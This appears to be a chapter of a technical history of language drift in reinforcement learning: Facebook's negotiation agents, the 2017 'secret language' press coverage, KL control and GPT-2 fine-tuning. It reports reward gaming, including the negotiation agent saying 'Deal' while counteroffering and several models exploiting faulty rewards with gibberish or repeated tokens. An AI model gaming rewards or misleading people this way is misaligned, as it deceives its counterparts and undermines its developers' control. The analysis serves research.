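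Accuracy on unseen objects reached 74.4% only after the researchers limited the answerer to four symbols and erased its memory between rounds. Two answers could form exactly 16 messages, and without memory the answerer could not make the second depend on the first. Each symbol now had a fixed meaning for each question, so that 1, for instance, always meant blue when the question was about color.

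Even this orderly code was not English. There are 24 ways to match four symbols to four colors, 24 ways for shapes, 24 for styles, and six ways to match three symbols to the three questions. That makes 82,944 codes of this kind. All of them earn full reward, and which one the agents learn depends on chance.

These agents never knew English, so the experiments do not show drift away from it, but they do show that a better reward would not always help. Liu and colleagues improved their captions by changing the reward. Kottur and colleagues' reward already measured exactly what the task required, yet it gave a readable code no higher score than an unreadable one.

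### Image-guessing agents that stayed in English

Das and colleagues thought that having agents invent a language for real photographs would be very difficult and would pointlessly reinvent English. They used a dataset of human conversations about 68,000 images, with ten questions and answers per image. The questioner sees a one-sentence caption, and the answerer sees the photograph. After each answer, the questioner predicts a list of numbers that describes the image, and both agents earn a reward equal to the improvement in the prediction.

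Das and colleagues first trained both agents on the human conversations for 15 passes over the data. In the next pass they used the supervised loss for the first nine rounds of each conversation and reinforcement learning for the last, and with every later pass they switched one more round to reinforcement learning. The schedule resembles MIXER's, with rounds of dialogue in place of words. They found both the initial training and the gradual switch crucial for getting meaningful dialogue and keeping it in natural language.

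After ten rounds, the reinforced pair ranked the correct image more than three percentile points higher than the supervised pair. The answerer also gave fewer evasive replies such as "I can't see". To check whether people could follow the dialogue, Das and colleagues showed them 16 images and asked which one the agents were discussing. The correct image had an average rank of 2.73 with the reinforced agents' dialogue and 3.70 with the supervised agents', where 1 is best. The researchers concluded that the agents were still using English.

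The test is a good check on meaning, since people would have guessed worse if the agents had used a private code. It is less informative about grammar, because a few well-chosen nouns may be enough to identify a picture. It does show that two agents can learn together and remain understandable to people, at least when human conversations supply part of the training for most of the run.

In one variant, Das and colleagues froze the questioner and trained the answerer on a mixed objective, with a weight of 1 on the supervised loss and 10 on the reward. This model was the best at picking out the human answer from 100 candidates. A few months later, Facebook's negotiation agents similarly combined a frozen partner with supervised training.

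### Facebook's negotiation game

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal*, trained agents to bargain in English. Two players must divide five to seven items (books, hats and balls) that both can see. Each player has private values for the items, and the full set is worth 10 points to each. The values never allow both players to get all 10. After talking, each player separately reports the agreed split. If the reports differ, both score zero, so the players need to understand each other even though they are partly rivals. They also score zero if they give up without a deal, which they may do after ten turns.

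Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, played the game with one another and produced 5,808 dialogues. They reached agreement in 80.1% of the dialogues and scored 6.0 points on average. The dialogues averaged 6.6 turns, with 7.6 words per turn, for a total of roughly 290,000 words.

The agents learned all their English from this dataset. They used gated recurrent units (GRUs), networks that read text one word at a time and keep a running summary. The GRU that produced the dialogue was 128 units wide, less than a third the width of Paulus and colleagues' summarizer. When two copies of the supervised agent talked to each other, 76% of their messages matched messages in the training data word for word. Researchers have since run the same game with much larger pretrained models.

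Lewis and colleagues then improved the supervised agent with REINFORCE. Each word xₜ that the agent wrote had the multiplier

R(xₜ) = γᵀ⁻ᵗ (r − μ)

where r is the agent's score in the finished negotiation, μ is the running average of such scores, T is the length of the dialogue and γ is 0.95. The exponent gives later words more weight. In a dialogue of 50 words, about the human average, the first word gets only 8% of the surplus. The multiplier depends on the deal alone and takes no account of whether the words are English.

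Lewis and colleagues tried self-play in which both agents learned from each conversation, and reported that "updating the parameters of both agents led to divergence from human language." They therefore trained one agent against a frozen copy of the supervised model, which responded to words roughly as the people in the dataset had. In the hat-and-ball example, a frozen partner means that q stays at 0.

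They also made one supervised update on human dialogues after every four reinforcement-learning updates. They limited the size of the gradient to 1.0 for both kinds of update, but the learning rate was 0.5 for supervised updates and 0.1 for reinforcement-learning updates. When the gradients are at that limit, one supervised update changes the network slightly more than four reinforcement-learning updates together. The run was also short, at 4,086 simulated conversations.

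#### What the agents gained

Lewis and colleagues also tested rollouts, which change how the agent chooses messages without changing its network. The agent samples ten possible messages, simulates the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sends the one with the highest expected score. The table gives the tested agent's average score first and its opponent's second.

| Agent | Against the supervised agent | Against people | Deals reached with people | Scores in those deals |
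|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 5.4 to 5.5 | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% | 6.2 to 7.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 to 4.2 | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% | 6.4 to 7.5 |
| Supervised with rollouts | 7.3 to 5.1 | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% | 7.1 to 7.4 |
| Reinforcement learning with rollouts | 8.3 to 4.2 | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% | 8.0 to 7.1 |

The agent trained with reinforcement learning easily beat the supervised agent, but little of its advantage carried over to negotiations with people. There it averaged 6.4 points in the deals it reached, against 6.2 for the supervised agent. It reached fewer deals, though, so its overall average was lower, at 4.3 against 4.7. Lewis and colleagues' statement that reinforcement learning beat supervised training in negotiations with humans is therefore true only of completed deals.

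The frozen partner helps explain the difference. Agents trained or guided by reward tended to rephrase the same demand every turn. This worked against the supervised model, which gave in too easily, but people often preferred to walk away with nothing. Freezing the partner stops the two agents from inventing a code together, but the policy can still learn to exploit the partner's weaknesses.

#### How far the language moved

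Lewis and colleagues measured distance from human language with perplexity, the exponential of the supervised loss per token. A perplexity of 5 means the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among five equally likely words. On human test dialogues, perplexity rose from 5.47 before reinforcement learning to 5.86 after it, an increase in loss of 0.07 nats per token. They cautioned that the increase might not mean worse language, since an agent with a different bargaining strategy will say different things.

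Their other measurements support this caution. They ranked each message a human had actually sent among 2,083 human messages by how well it suited the agent, so a lower rank means a more human-like agent. The average rank was 522 for the supervised agent and 518 for the one with reinforcement learning. Adding rollouts raised the supervised agent's average rank to 844 without changing its network, so this large departure from human behavior came from choosing different messages, not from a loss of English.

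However, perplexity on human text is a poor test for a private code. It measures how much less probability the model gives to what people write, but not what the model writes instead. A model that had moved just under 7% of its probability at every word onto strings that no person would use would show the same rise, from 5.47 to 5.86. Better evidence that the agents still wrote usable English comes from their negotiations with people, few of whom appeared to realize they were talking to a machine.

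The agent with both reinforcement learning and rollouts often began a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then made a counteroffer, which people found frustrating. These sentences were good English, but "Deal" no longer meant that the agent accepted the offer. In the human dialogues, such words usually came just before the end, and the other player rarely went on bargaining. Lewis and colleagues suggested that the agent had learned this association and used the words to make acceptance more likely.

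### The "secret language" story of 2017

Lewis and colleagues described the drift between two learning agents in one sentence, without an example, and did not call it a language. Facebook, however, wrote in its announcement, which Snopes dates to 14 June 2017, that the agents had "developed their own language for negotiating". Adrienne LaFrance of the *Atlantic* then wrote about what she called a "buried line" in the report, and by 16 June the Poetry Foundation had covered the story in *Machines Develop Non-Human Language* (2017).

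The transcript that later made the story famous appeared in LaFrance's follow-up, which Nextgov reprinted as *What an AI's Non-Human Language Actually Looks Like* (2017). An agent called Bob wrote "i can i i everything else" followed by a row of periods. The other agent, Alice, replied "balls have zero to me", then repeated "to me" and ended the line with "to". Over six exchanges Alice's message barely changed, while Bob's varied mainly in how many times it contained "i". A Facebook spokesperson told LaFrance that conversations like this sometimes still ended in a deal.

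In mid-July *Fast Company* ran a longer report, in which Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, explained that the agents had no reward for sticking to English. He suggested that they might use repetition for counting, so that saying "the" five times could mean wanting five of something. The report also wrongly described the system as a generative adversarial network, which trains a generator to fool a second network that judges its output. Slashdot's *Facebook's AI Keeps Inventing Languages That Humans Can't Understand* repeated a line from the report, "Then they stopped it", which was probably one origin of the claim that followed.

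Between 30 July and 1 August, many outlets reported that Facebook had shut down an AI system because it had invented its own language. Newslaundry, in *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI* (2017), traced most of the Indian coverage to a wire agency that cited the website Tech Times, which linked to another site, Inquisitr. Gadgets 360 wrote in *Facebook Shuts Down AI System After Bots Create Language Humans Can't Understand* that Facebook shut the system down because "things got out of hand". International Business Times' *Facebook shuts down AI experiment* quoted the robotics professor Kevin Warwick, who warned that the same ability in military robots could be lethal. The Register, rebutting the claims in *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots* (2017), noted that an Australian television channel had called the episode an "artificial intelligence emergency".

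Batra replied in a Facebook post on the evening of 31 July. He called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible", Business Standard reported, and said that agents inventing codes was a decades-old field of research. Mike Lewis told Snopes, "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down." He also said that the team had stopped the experiments in which the agents misused English words and had changed the training, because they wanted agents that could talk to people. The press had reported the end of a few training runs as a panicked shutdown of the whole project.

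#### Code or broken text

It is less clear that Bob and Alice had a language at all. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) interprets one of Bob's lines as "I'll have three, and you have everything else" and describes the code as efficient. The changing number of "i"s fits that reading. But Alice's lines do not look efficient. They were more than twice as long as the average human message in the game, and the reward did not favor short messages. The stray "to" at the end suggests that Alice's messages ran until they reached a length limit, much like the captions from models trained on SPICE.

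Successful deals also do not prove that the messages carried information. Both agents could see the same items, so two agents that trained together might have learned a fixed rule, such as one taking the hats and the other the balls, and reached many deals whatever they wrote. Lewis and colleagues did not report testing this, for example by giving each agent messages from a different negotiation and checking whether they reached fewer deals. Some of the famous transcript may therefore be degenerate text that did not lower the score. Kottur and colleagues, by contrast, could list what each symbol in their final code meant.

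Lewis told Snopes that the agents in the early experiments were rewarded only for achieving their goal, and that the team later used established techniques to reward correct English. The runs that drifted therefore seem to have had two learning agents and no supervised updates, whereas the published system had a frozen partner and supervised updates. Lewis and colleagues did not test the frozen partner and the supervised updates separately. Results from the image-guessing agents suggest that supervised training on human dialogue may be enough to prevent drift even when both partners learn, though that was a different task with far more human text. Researchers later measured this kind of drift directly in translation games.

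## KL control: penalizing distance from the pretrained model, 2016 to 2019

KL control reduces the reward by a penalty for distance from the reference model. Unlike the supervised updates that helped keep negotiating agents in English, it needs no human examples of the task. Control theorists had worked out most of the mathematics about ten years before anyone used it to adjust a model trained on human-made sequences.

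### Origins in control theory

*Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (Todorov, 2006) considers a system that moves at random between states, such as a walker wandering over a grid. A controller can change the probability of each move, but incurs a penalty equal to the KL divergence between the changed probabilities and the original ones. Todorov chose this penalty because it made the problem easy to solve. Finding the best action usually takes a search at every state, but with the KL penalty it can be calculated from a formula. The best probability for each move is its original probability times an exponential factor that is larger for better destinations, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1, so a move that was impossible in the original system stays impossible.

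Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, derived the same kind of formula for whole sequences of moves. In one of their examples, a program had to take down a tower of four blocks and rebuild it elsewhere on a ring. Moving the first block left or right was equally good, and the optimal controller gave both moves the same probability. A controller that minimized the ordinary cost alone could have moved it left every time. Versions of this theory developed under several names, which Levine (2018) lists in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*.

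Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2012), in *On Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning by Approximate Inference*, penalized distance from the previous round's policy. They proved that after enough rounds the expected cost falls to the lowest value achievable without a penalty. This penalty therefore makes each step smaller but does not keep the policy near its starting point.

Sequence Tutor, which Jaques and colleagues first circulated in 2016, adapted Rawlik and colleagues' algorithm but used a frozen network trained on human-made data as the anchor. Jaques and colleagues expected hand-written rewards to be incomplete, so they wanted the policy to learn most of its behavior from the data and use the reward only to correct particular faults.

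### The objective and its two parts

Let ρ(y) be the probability of a text y under the reference model and π(y) its probability under the policy. KL control maximizes

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β KL(π, ρ)

where y is sampled from the policy. Jaques and colleagues divided the reward by a constant c instead of multiplying the penalty by β, which gives the same optimum when β = c. The penalty splits into two parts:

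−β KL(π, ρ) = β E[ln ρ(y)] + β H(π)

The log-probability term, E[ln ρ(y)], is high when the policy generates text that is likely under the reference model. H(π) is the entropy, −E[ln π(y)], which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many texts.

If a developer keeps only the log-probability term, the objective is the expected value of r(y) + β ln ρ(y). This is just another reward, so the optimal policy always writes whichever text scores highest on it. Like Li and colleagues' third score for chatbot replies, it does not reward variety. Researchers later used a language model's likelihood this way, as a reward in translation games. Keeping only the entropy term rewards variety but not fluency, because it is equivalent to penalizing distance from a reference model that gives every string the same probability, and almost all strings are gibberish.

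### The optimum and a three-text example

The policy that maximizes J is

π*(y) = ρ(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of ρ(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all texts, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Putting π* into the definition of KL divergence gives

KL(π, π*) = KL(π, ρ) − E[r(y)]/β + ln Z

and multiplying by β and rearranging gives

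J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π, π*)

Z does not depend on the policy, and KL(π, π*) reaches its minimum of zero only when π = π*, so only π* maximizes J.

Suppose that only three texts are possible. The reference model writes a bland text with probability 0.9, a cheerful one with probability 0.1 and gibberish with probability 10⁻⁹ (the first two figures are rounded). A faulty reward gives the bland text 0, the cheerful text 2 and the gibberish 8. The table shows, for four values of β, the optimal policy and the single text that would be optimal with the log-probability term alone.

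| β | Bland | Cheerful | Gibberish | Log-probability term alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% | 0.0002% | Always bland |
| 0.5 | 14% | 86% | 0.14% | Always cheerful |
| 0.4 | 5.5% | 91.5% | 3.0% | Always cheerful |
| 0.3 | 0.2% | 17% | 83% | Always gibberish |

Lowering β from 1 to 0.5 does what a developer would want, since most of the output becomes cheerful and gibberish remains rare. A further reduction to 0.3 ruins the output. Gibberish overtakes the cheerful text when β falls below

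(8 − 2) / ln(0.1 / 10⁻⁹) = 6 / 18.4 = 0.33

The numerator is how much more reward gibberish gets than the cheerful text, and the denominator depends on how much less likely gibberish is under the reference model. A stronger reference model that gave gibberish a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ would lower the threshold to 0.15, and at β = 0.3 the share of gibberish would drop from 83% to less than a millionth of one percent. A better reward that gave gibberish 3 instead of 8 would lower the threshold to 0.05. If gibberish scored below 2, it could not overtake the cheerful text at any β. The penalty, the pretrained model and the reward can therefore substitute for one another, and because all three changed in the same few years, it is hard to credit any one of them.

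*When Do Gaussian Priors Fail?* (2026) derives a similar critical β for a model of continuous data instead of text and finds that this value depends mainly on how widely the reference distribution spreads around its peaks.

The formula also limits how much variety the penalty can preserve. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that the penalty prevents collapse because the penalized optimum gives some probability to everything the reference model can produce. But that probability can be tiny. In the example, the bland text falls from 90% to 0.2% at β = 0.3. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) makes the more useful point that with a small β, the target of the penalized objective is itself a concentrated distribution, so a policy that matches it perfectly will have lost most of its variety.

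### Melodies and molecules

Jaques and colleagues first tested Sequence Tutor on music. They trained a recurrent network with one layer of 100 cells to predict the next note in 30,000 songs. The network had 38 possible actions at each step. Its melodies wandered and often got stuck on one note.

The reward came from a textbook on composition and favored melodies that stayed in key, began on the tonic (the home note), followed large leaps with a suitable resolution, and repeated short motifs. It subtracted 100 points for each excessively repeated note. With c = 0.5, the formula for the optimum multiplies the probability of such a note by e⁻²⁰⁰, so the reward was bound to override the reference model on this rule.

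They used variants of Q-learning instead of REINFORCE. In these methods, a network estimates the total reward that will follow each possible next token. The "Q" variant included only the log-probability term, while Ψ-learning and G-learning used the full penalty. The results come from 100,000 melodies per model.

| | Supervised | Q | Ψ | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excessively repeated notes | 63.3% | 0.0% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
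| Notes in a motif | 5.9% | 75.7% | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Leaps resolved | 77.2% | 91.1% | 90.0% | 52.2% |
| Melodies starting on the tonic | 0.9% | 28.8% | 28.7% | 0.0% |
| Notes out of key | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 28.7% |

Another model was trained on the music rules alone, without a reference model. The average log-probability of its notes under the original network fell to −3.65, a probability of about 1 in 38, so the original network predicted them no better than a blind guess would. All three versions of Sequence Tutor stayed above that level through three million training steps.

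This is good evidence that the anchor preserved information from the songs, but weaker evidence that it preserved quality. The original supervised network repeated notes so often that a better melody had to be less probable under it. In a listening test with 192 ratings, people preferred all three versions of Sequence Tutor to that network. They did not hear the model trained without a reference, so the test does not measure how much the anchor contributed to the improvement.

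Listeners rated the Q melodies about as highly as the Ψ melodies, although the Q objective had no entropy term and so its optimal policy always plays the same thing. Jaques and colleagues avoided this by sampling notes in proportion to the exponential of their estimated values, which restored some randomness. The listeners also compared melodies in pairs, which would be a poor way to detect a lack of variety across thousands of them.

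The gap between Ψ-learning and G-learning is more surprising, because both algorithms have the same optimum. Ψ-learning ended with 0.6% of notes out of key and G-learning with 28.7%, so the formula for the optimum was a poor predictor of where either run would end. Jaques and colleagues suspected that G-learning preserved the reference model's tendency to repeat notes because it multiplies that model's probabilities directly into the policy.

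For the second test, they generated molecules as strings in SMILES, a chemical notation in which "CCCCC" is a chain of five carbon atoms. Only 30.3% of the supervised network's strings described valid molecules. The reward combined validity with automatic scores for ease of synthesis, resemblance to known drugs, and logP, which measures how readily a molecule dissolves in oil compared with water.

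The model exploited this reward by writing "N" again and again, or long chains such as "CCCCC…", which have an unrealistically high logP. Jaques and colleagues had to add hand-written penalties for strings that were shorter, or had more consecutive carbons, than any in the training data. With these penalties, 35.8% of the strings were valid and average logP rose from 2.07 to 4.21. The drug-likeness score fell from 0.678 to 0.417 because the molecules had become too simple.

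The reference model gave little protection here because it did not assign such strings a very low probability. Carbon is the most common symbol in the notation. If a model gives another "C" a probability of 0.5 each time, a run of ten has a probability of about 0.001, a million times that of the gibberish in the three-text example. Short strings also tend to incur little penalty, since KL accumulates over tokens and a one-letter answer has very few. The penalty is therefore least useful against an exploit in which each token is fairly probable given the ones before it.

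### Dialogue trained on a fixed set of conversations

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, applied KL control to chatbots. Over several months, they collected 14,232 pairs of a user's message and a model's reply from people's online conversations with more than 40 dialogue models. They then trained new models on this fixed set, with no further conversations until the final test. A chatbot that learns while talking to the public may pick up bad behavior, and offline training lets developers check it before the public uses it.

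Offline training also makes Q-learning less reliable. The algorithm selects the next word with the highest estimated value, and with a vocabulary of 20,000 words, some estimates will be far too high by accident. Trying these words would expose the errors, but a model trained offline can't try them, so the errors lead it toward text that the data hardly covers. The KL penalty counteracts this by keeping the policy close to a pretrained model of ordinary conversation.

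The reward depended mostly on how users had responded, and was higher when they sounded positive, wrote more, kept talking or typed "ha". It was also higher when the chatbot's reply was close in meaning to the user's message. One part depended only on the chatbot's own words, giving half a point for a question word and half for a question mark. Jaques and colleagues expected the model to exploit this part easily.

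They compared three models with KL control against three without. The first baseline, Batch Q, was plain offline Q-learning. The second made its value estimates more cautious by running the network several times with random parts switched off and taking the lowest estimate. The third, DBCQ, drew candidate words from the pretrained model and chose the one with the highest estimated value. Ninety Mechanical Turk workers chatted with the models for at least three turns and rated them from 1 to 7.

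| Model | KL penalty | Quality | Fluency | Diversity | Relatedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBCQ | No | 1.64 | 1.87 | 3.13 | 1.84 |
| Batch Q | No | 1.87 | 2.36 | 2.20 | 1.91 |
| Batch Q, cautious estimates | No | 1.85 | 2.46 | 2.46 | 1.98 |
| KL-control Q | Yes | 2.38 | 3.24 | 3.42 | 2.38 |
| KL-control Ψ | Yes | 2.33 | 3.73 | 2.82 | 2.31 |
| KL-control Ψ, several averaged reference models | Yes | 2.60 | 3.47 | 3.00 | 2.49 |

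Every reply from Batch Q contained a question and ran to the 30-token limit. When the user asked what was up, it generated "where did you get??, that sounds so exciting". The KL-control model responded that it was glad to see the user. Its English was still odd in places ("that's really nice to me"), but it had moved toward polite and cheerful phrases that the pretrained model already used, similar to the cheerful text in the example above.

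DBCQ had the lowest fluency even though it took every candidate word from the pretrained model. Jaques and colleagues explain that its value estimates had drifted during training, so it picked strange words from among the plausible ones. Its fairly high diversity rating reflects this randomness. Restricting the choice of words at the end did not make up for training the value estimates without tying them to the pretrained model.

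The models shared reward, data and settings, so this experiment comes close to isolating the effect of the penalty. Adding it raised fluency by about a point on a scale where the baselines scored near 2.4. Other models, all with KL control, were each trained on a single part of the reward. The one trained only to ask questions had the highest fluency rating of all, 4.31. Batch Q had badly exploited this same part of the reward, so with the penalty a model could be trained on an easily gamed reward and still write comparatively good English.

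The KL penalty prevented most of the damage that reinforcement learning did in the baselines. The KL-control models also got more positive reactions than the pretrained model, but people did not rate their quality any higher. Jaques and colleagues blamed the reward, which left out much of what makes a good conversation.

### The penalized objective as Bayesian inference

Three years later Korbak and colleagues offered an explanation of why the penalty works. Bayesian inference multiplies each prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence. The formula for π* has the same structure, with ρ(y) as the prior and exp(r(y)/β) as the likelihood.

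To make the comparison exact, they set β = 1 and treated exp(r(y)) as the probability that a text meets the goal. No probability exceeds 1, so the reward must then be zero or negative, but subtracting a constant from every reward ensures this without changing π*. For example, if r(y) is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, π* is the reference model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. Because J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π, π*), training on the penalized objective approximates this posterior distribution, a technique that statisticians call variational inference.

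In the three-text example, the prior odds are 100 million to 1 in favor of the cheerful text over gibberish. At β = 1, the six-point difference in reward counts as evidence of about 400 to 1 for gibberish, which is far too weak to overcome the prior. At β = 0.3, it counts as 485 million to 1, and the posterior odds are nearly 5 to 1 for gibberish. With a small β, the reward counts as very strong evidence, which is reasonable only if the reward is reliable.

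Without the penalty there is no prior, and the optimal model produces only the highest-scoring text. Korbak and colleagues concluded that the penalized method succeeds because it minimizes a divergence, not because it maximizes reward. In support, they noted that reinforcement learning without the penalty leads to degenerate text, while methods that pull a model toward a target distribution without reinforcement learning work well.

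The claim about training without the penalty is too general. Liu and colleagues trained a captioning model on a mixture of SPICE and CIDEr, with neither a KL penalty nor a supervised term, and it wrote ordinary sentences. Korbak and colleagues also count the broken summaries of Paulus and colleagues as distribution collapse, but a fully collapsed model writes only the highest-scoring text, which under a good reward would be one excellent summary per article. Paulus and colleagues' summaries broke down because ROUGE rewarded fragments. The Bayesian argument therefore explains why maximizing reward alone destroys variety under almost any reward, but it explains broken language only when the reward is also faulty.

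Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that their theory offers little help in choosing β and does not explain why, in Anthropic's experiments, the average reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence during training.

### Runs that stop before the optimum

Real training usually stops long before it reaches either optimum, collapsed or Bayesian. Rawlik and colleagues' moving anchor helps to show how much this matters. If a whole text counts as one action, each round multiplies its probability by exp(η r(y)), where η is the step size, and then rescales. After n rounds the policy is proportional to

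ρ(y) · exp(nη r(y))

which is the optimum for a fixed penalty with β = 1/(nη). With η = 1/30, the policy after 30 rounds is the one in the table for β = 1. After 60 rounds it is the one for β = 0.5, and after 100 rounds the one for β = 0.3.

In this idealized case, a developer who stops after 60 rounds gets mostly cheerful text with no fixed penalty, and one who continues to 100 gets mostly gibberish. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* describes the same steady movement, in which the log ratio of two outcomes' probabilities changes linearly. So even when the optimum is collapsed, a short run without the penalty may not produce bad text. A fixed penalty gives the policy somewhere to settle, so the developer does not need to know when to stop.

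The calculation ignores that policy-gradient training can reinforce only what it samples. Whether the policy ever reaches a text with a probability of 10⁻⁹ depends on whether partial progress toward it earns a reward. Eight odd words in a row, each with a probability of 7.5%, make a text about that rare. If every odd word raises the reward a little, as sentence fragments did with ROUGE, the policy will often sample the first one and can learn the rest one at a time. If only the complete string earns a reward, the policy can't learn it word by word.

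Some variety does disappear well before the optimum. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that, without the KL penalty, the diversity of a model's output fell continuously during training on path-finding tasks. Adding the penalty preserved diversity but lowered accuracy on the training tasks, and it helped only if the original model was already reasonably capable.

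The dialogue experiment suggests that early stopping is not always enough to prevent language drift either. Jaques and colleagues trained every model for only 800 to 1,000 batches of 32 examples, or about two passes through the data, and kept the best version of each by early stopping. Batch Q, which had no KL penalty, still wrote strings of broken questions. Unreliable offline value estimates may have contributed as much to its errors as the missing penalty did, so the result does not carry over directly to REINFORCE and similar methods. In the same year, OpenAI used the KL penalty with a policy-gradient method to train GPT-2, a far stronger pretrained model.

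## GPT-2 with and without the penalty, and how it became standard, 2019 to 2022

GPT-2 gave reinforcement learning a much better starting point than the recurrent networks of the earlier experiments. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, mainly used a 774-million-parameter version that OpenAI had pretrained on web pages. They also included a few samples from GPT-2 fine-tuned without a KL penalty. These samples are the closest thing from the period to a controlled test of the penalty in policy-gradient training of a pretrained transformer.

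### Training GPT-2 on human choices

In two of their tasks, the policy read 32 to 64 tokens from a book and wrote the next 24. Labelers saw four continuations and picked the most positive one or, in the other task, the most vividly descriptive. Ziegler and colleagues then trained a reward model to predict these choices. If it scores the four options r₀ to r₃, its predicted probability that a labeler picks option b is

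exp(r_b) / (exp(r₀) + exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + exp(r₃))

and training raises this probability for the option the labeler actually picked. They rescaled the scores so that the reference model's own continuations averaged 0 with a standard deviation of 1.

They trained the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient algorithm from 2017 that works in rounds. In each round, it samples a batch of texts, scores them and makes several updates, but it does not reward moving a token's probability more than about 20% from its value at the start of the round. This limits the change in each round but not the total. At 20% per round, a token can go from a probability of one in a million to near certainty in 76 rounds, and a full run of 2 million continuations had nearly 2,000 rounds.

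The reward for a continuation y of a prompt x was

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

where π is the policy and ρ the reference model. This is KL control, with the same optimum as before. OpenAI's code splits the penalty among the tokens. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), which reconstructs that code, illustrates this with the prompt "usually" and the response ", he would". The table below uses its log probabilities, a score of 0.4 from the reward model and a β of 0.15.

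| Token | ln ρ | ln π after one update | Difference | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| , | −3.32 | −3.65 | −0.33 | 0.05 |
| he | −5.00 | −5.04 | −0.04 | 0.01 |
| would | −3.87 | −3.23 | 0.64 | −0.10 + 0.40 = 0.30 |

The total is 0.36, slightly below the score of 0.4, because the policy gives this response a higher probability than the reference model does. Hugging Face's formula adds β times the difference, but the code must subtract it, because adding it would reward drift. The reward model's score is given only at the end of the response, whereas the penalty applies at the word that departed from the reference model, so the penalty gives the policy much more specific feedback.

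### Reasons for the penalty

Ziegler and colleagues expected the penalty to act as an entropy bonus and to keep the policy in the range where the reward model is valid. In the style tasks, it was also part of the task definition, since labelers judged style and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. The written instructions for the sentiment task cover the mood of the passage and offensive content but not grammar.

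Another way to keep the reward model accurate is to collect new labels on the policy's latest output during training. Labelers can then reject any gibberish, and the retrained reward model will score it low. Ziegler and colleagues tried this in the style tasks and found almost no benefit. Labelers comparing the results with and without fresh labels split 50 to 50 on sentiment and 52 to 48 on descriptiveness. The KL penalty applied in both cases, so the policy probably never moved far enough from the original model for the original labels to become a problem.

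"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" also gave a fixed reward of −1 to any continuation without a period between tokens 16 and 24. This rule penalized unfinished endings, which overlap metrics such as ROUGE had often failed to penalize. Labelers preferred continuations from the model trained on 5,000 human choices to the original GPT-2's 88% of the time for sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness.

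### A controller for β

Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose a target distance and adjusted β during training:

e = (KL − target) / target, limited to the range −0.2 to 0.2

new β = β · (1 + 0.1e)

Suppose the target is 6 nats, the current KL is 9 and β is 0.15. The error is 0.5, which the limit reduces to 0.2, so β rises by 2% to 0.153. If the KL were 5.4 instead, the error would be −0.1 and β would fall by 1% to 0.1485. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert traces the idea to an early variant of PPO that doubled or halved β.

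The KL targets were 6 nats for descriptiveness and 10 for sentiment, which let the policy move far from the reference model. A policy that produces only one kind of text, but otherwise keeps the reference model's proportions, has a KL of −ln p, where p is the fraction of the reference model's samples that are of that kind. At 10 nats, every sample from the policy could therefore be of a kind that GPT-2 produces once in 22,000 samples.

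β can rise by at most 2% at a time, so doubling it takes 35 adjustments, and the KL can jump before the controller has raised β enough to contain it. Hugging Face saw such jumps when it compared two versions of Adam, the rule that converts gradients into updates. The version in the PyTorch programming library made larger early updates than the one OpenAI had used. Results were similar with the smallest GPT-2, but with a much larger one the KL in one run reached 17.5 nats. This happened despite the penalty and target, so keeping the policy close to the original model also depended on the size of the updates.

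### Training without the penalty

For a more controlled experiment, Ziegler and colleagues replaced the labelers with a sentiment classifier, a small transformer trained on Amazon reviews. The reward was the classifier's log odds that a text was positive, so a score of 0 means a 50% probability and 8 means 99.97%. They removed the KL penalty from two runs and gave one of them an entropy bonus instead. Both policies wrote gibberish that scored about 8 on average.

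The policy with neither safeguard wrote "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" in all six published samples, which continue three different passages. The policy with the entropy bonus varied its output, but only by rearranging fragments such as "prisingly", "Liam" and "Love this ride instantly tightly".

The bonus had a target of 30 nats over 24 tokens, or 1.25 nats per token, equivalent to an even choice among three or four tokens at every position. The bonus prevented the complete collapse onto one string but did not improve the grammar, as the theory predicts.

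With the penalty, the same kind of reward produced English. After a passage about a county politician, one clumsy but grammatical continuation began "He was a real hero to the people in town" and then repeated the first half of the sentence. People still preferred the model trained on human choices to the one trained on the classifier in 77% of cases.

A rough calculation shows why the penalty blocks the gibberish. If GPT-2 gives each of the string's 24 tokens an average probability of about 1 in 1,000, a policy that always writes the string has a KL divergence of 24 × ln 1,000 = 166 nats from the reference model. The penalty then outweighs the eight points of reward unless β is below 8/166, or about 0.05.

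The two failed runs rule out some simple explanations for the later disappearance of degenerate text. GPT-2 already wrote good English, but its pretraining did not protect the policy without the penalty. Neither did an entropy bonus or PPO's limit on the change in each round.

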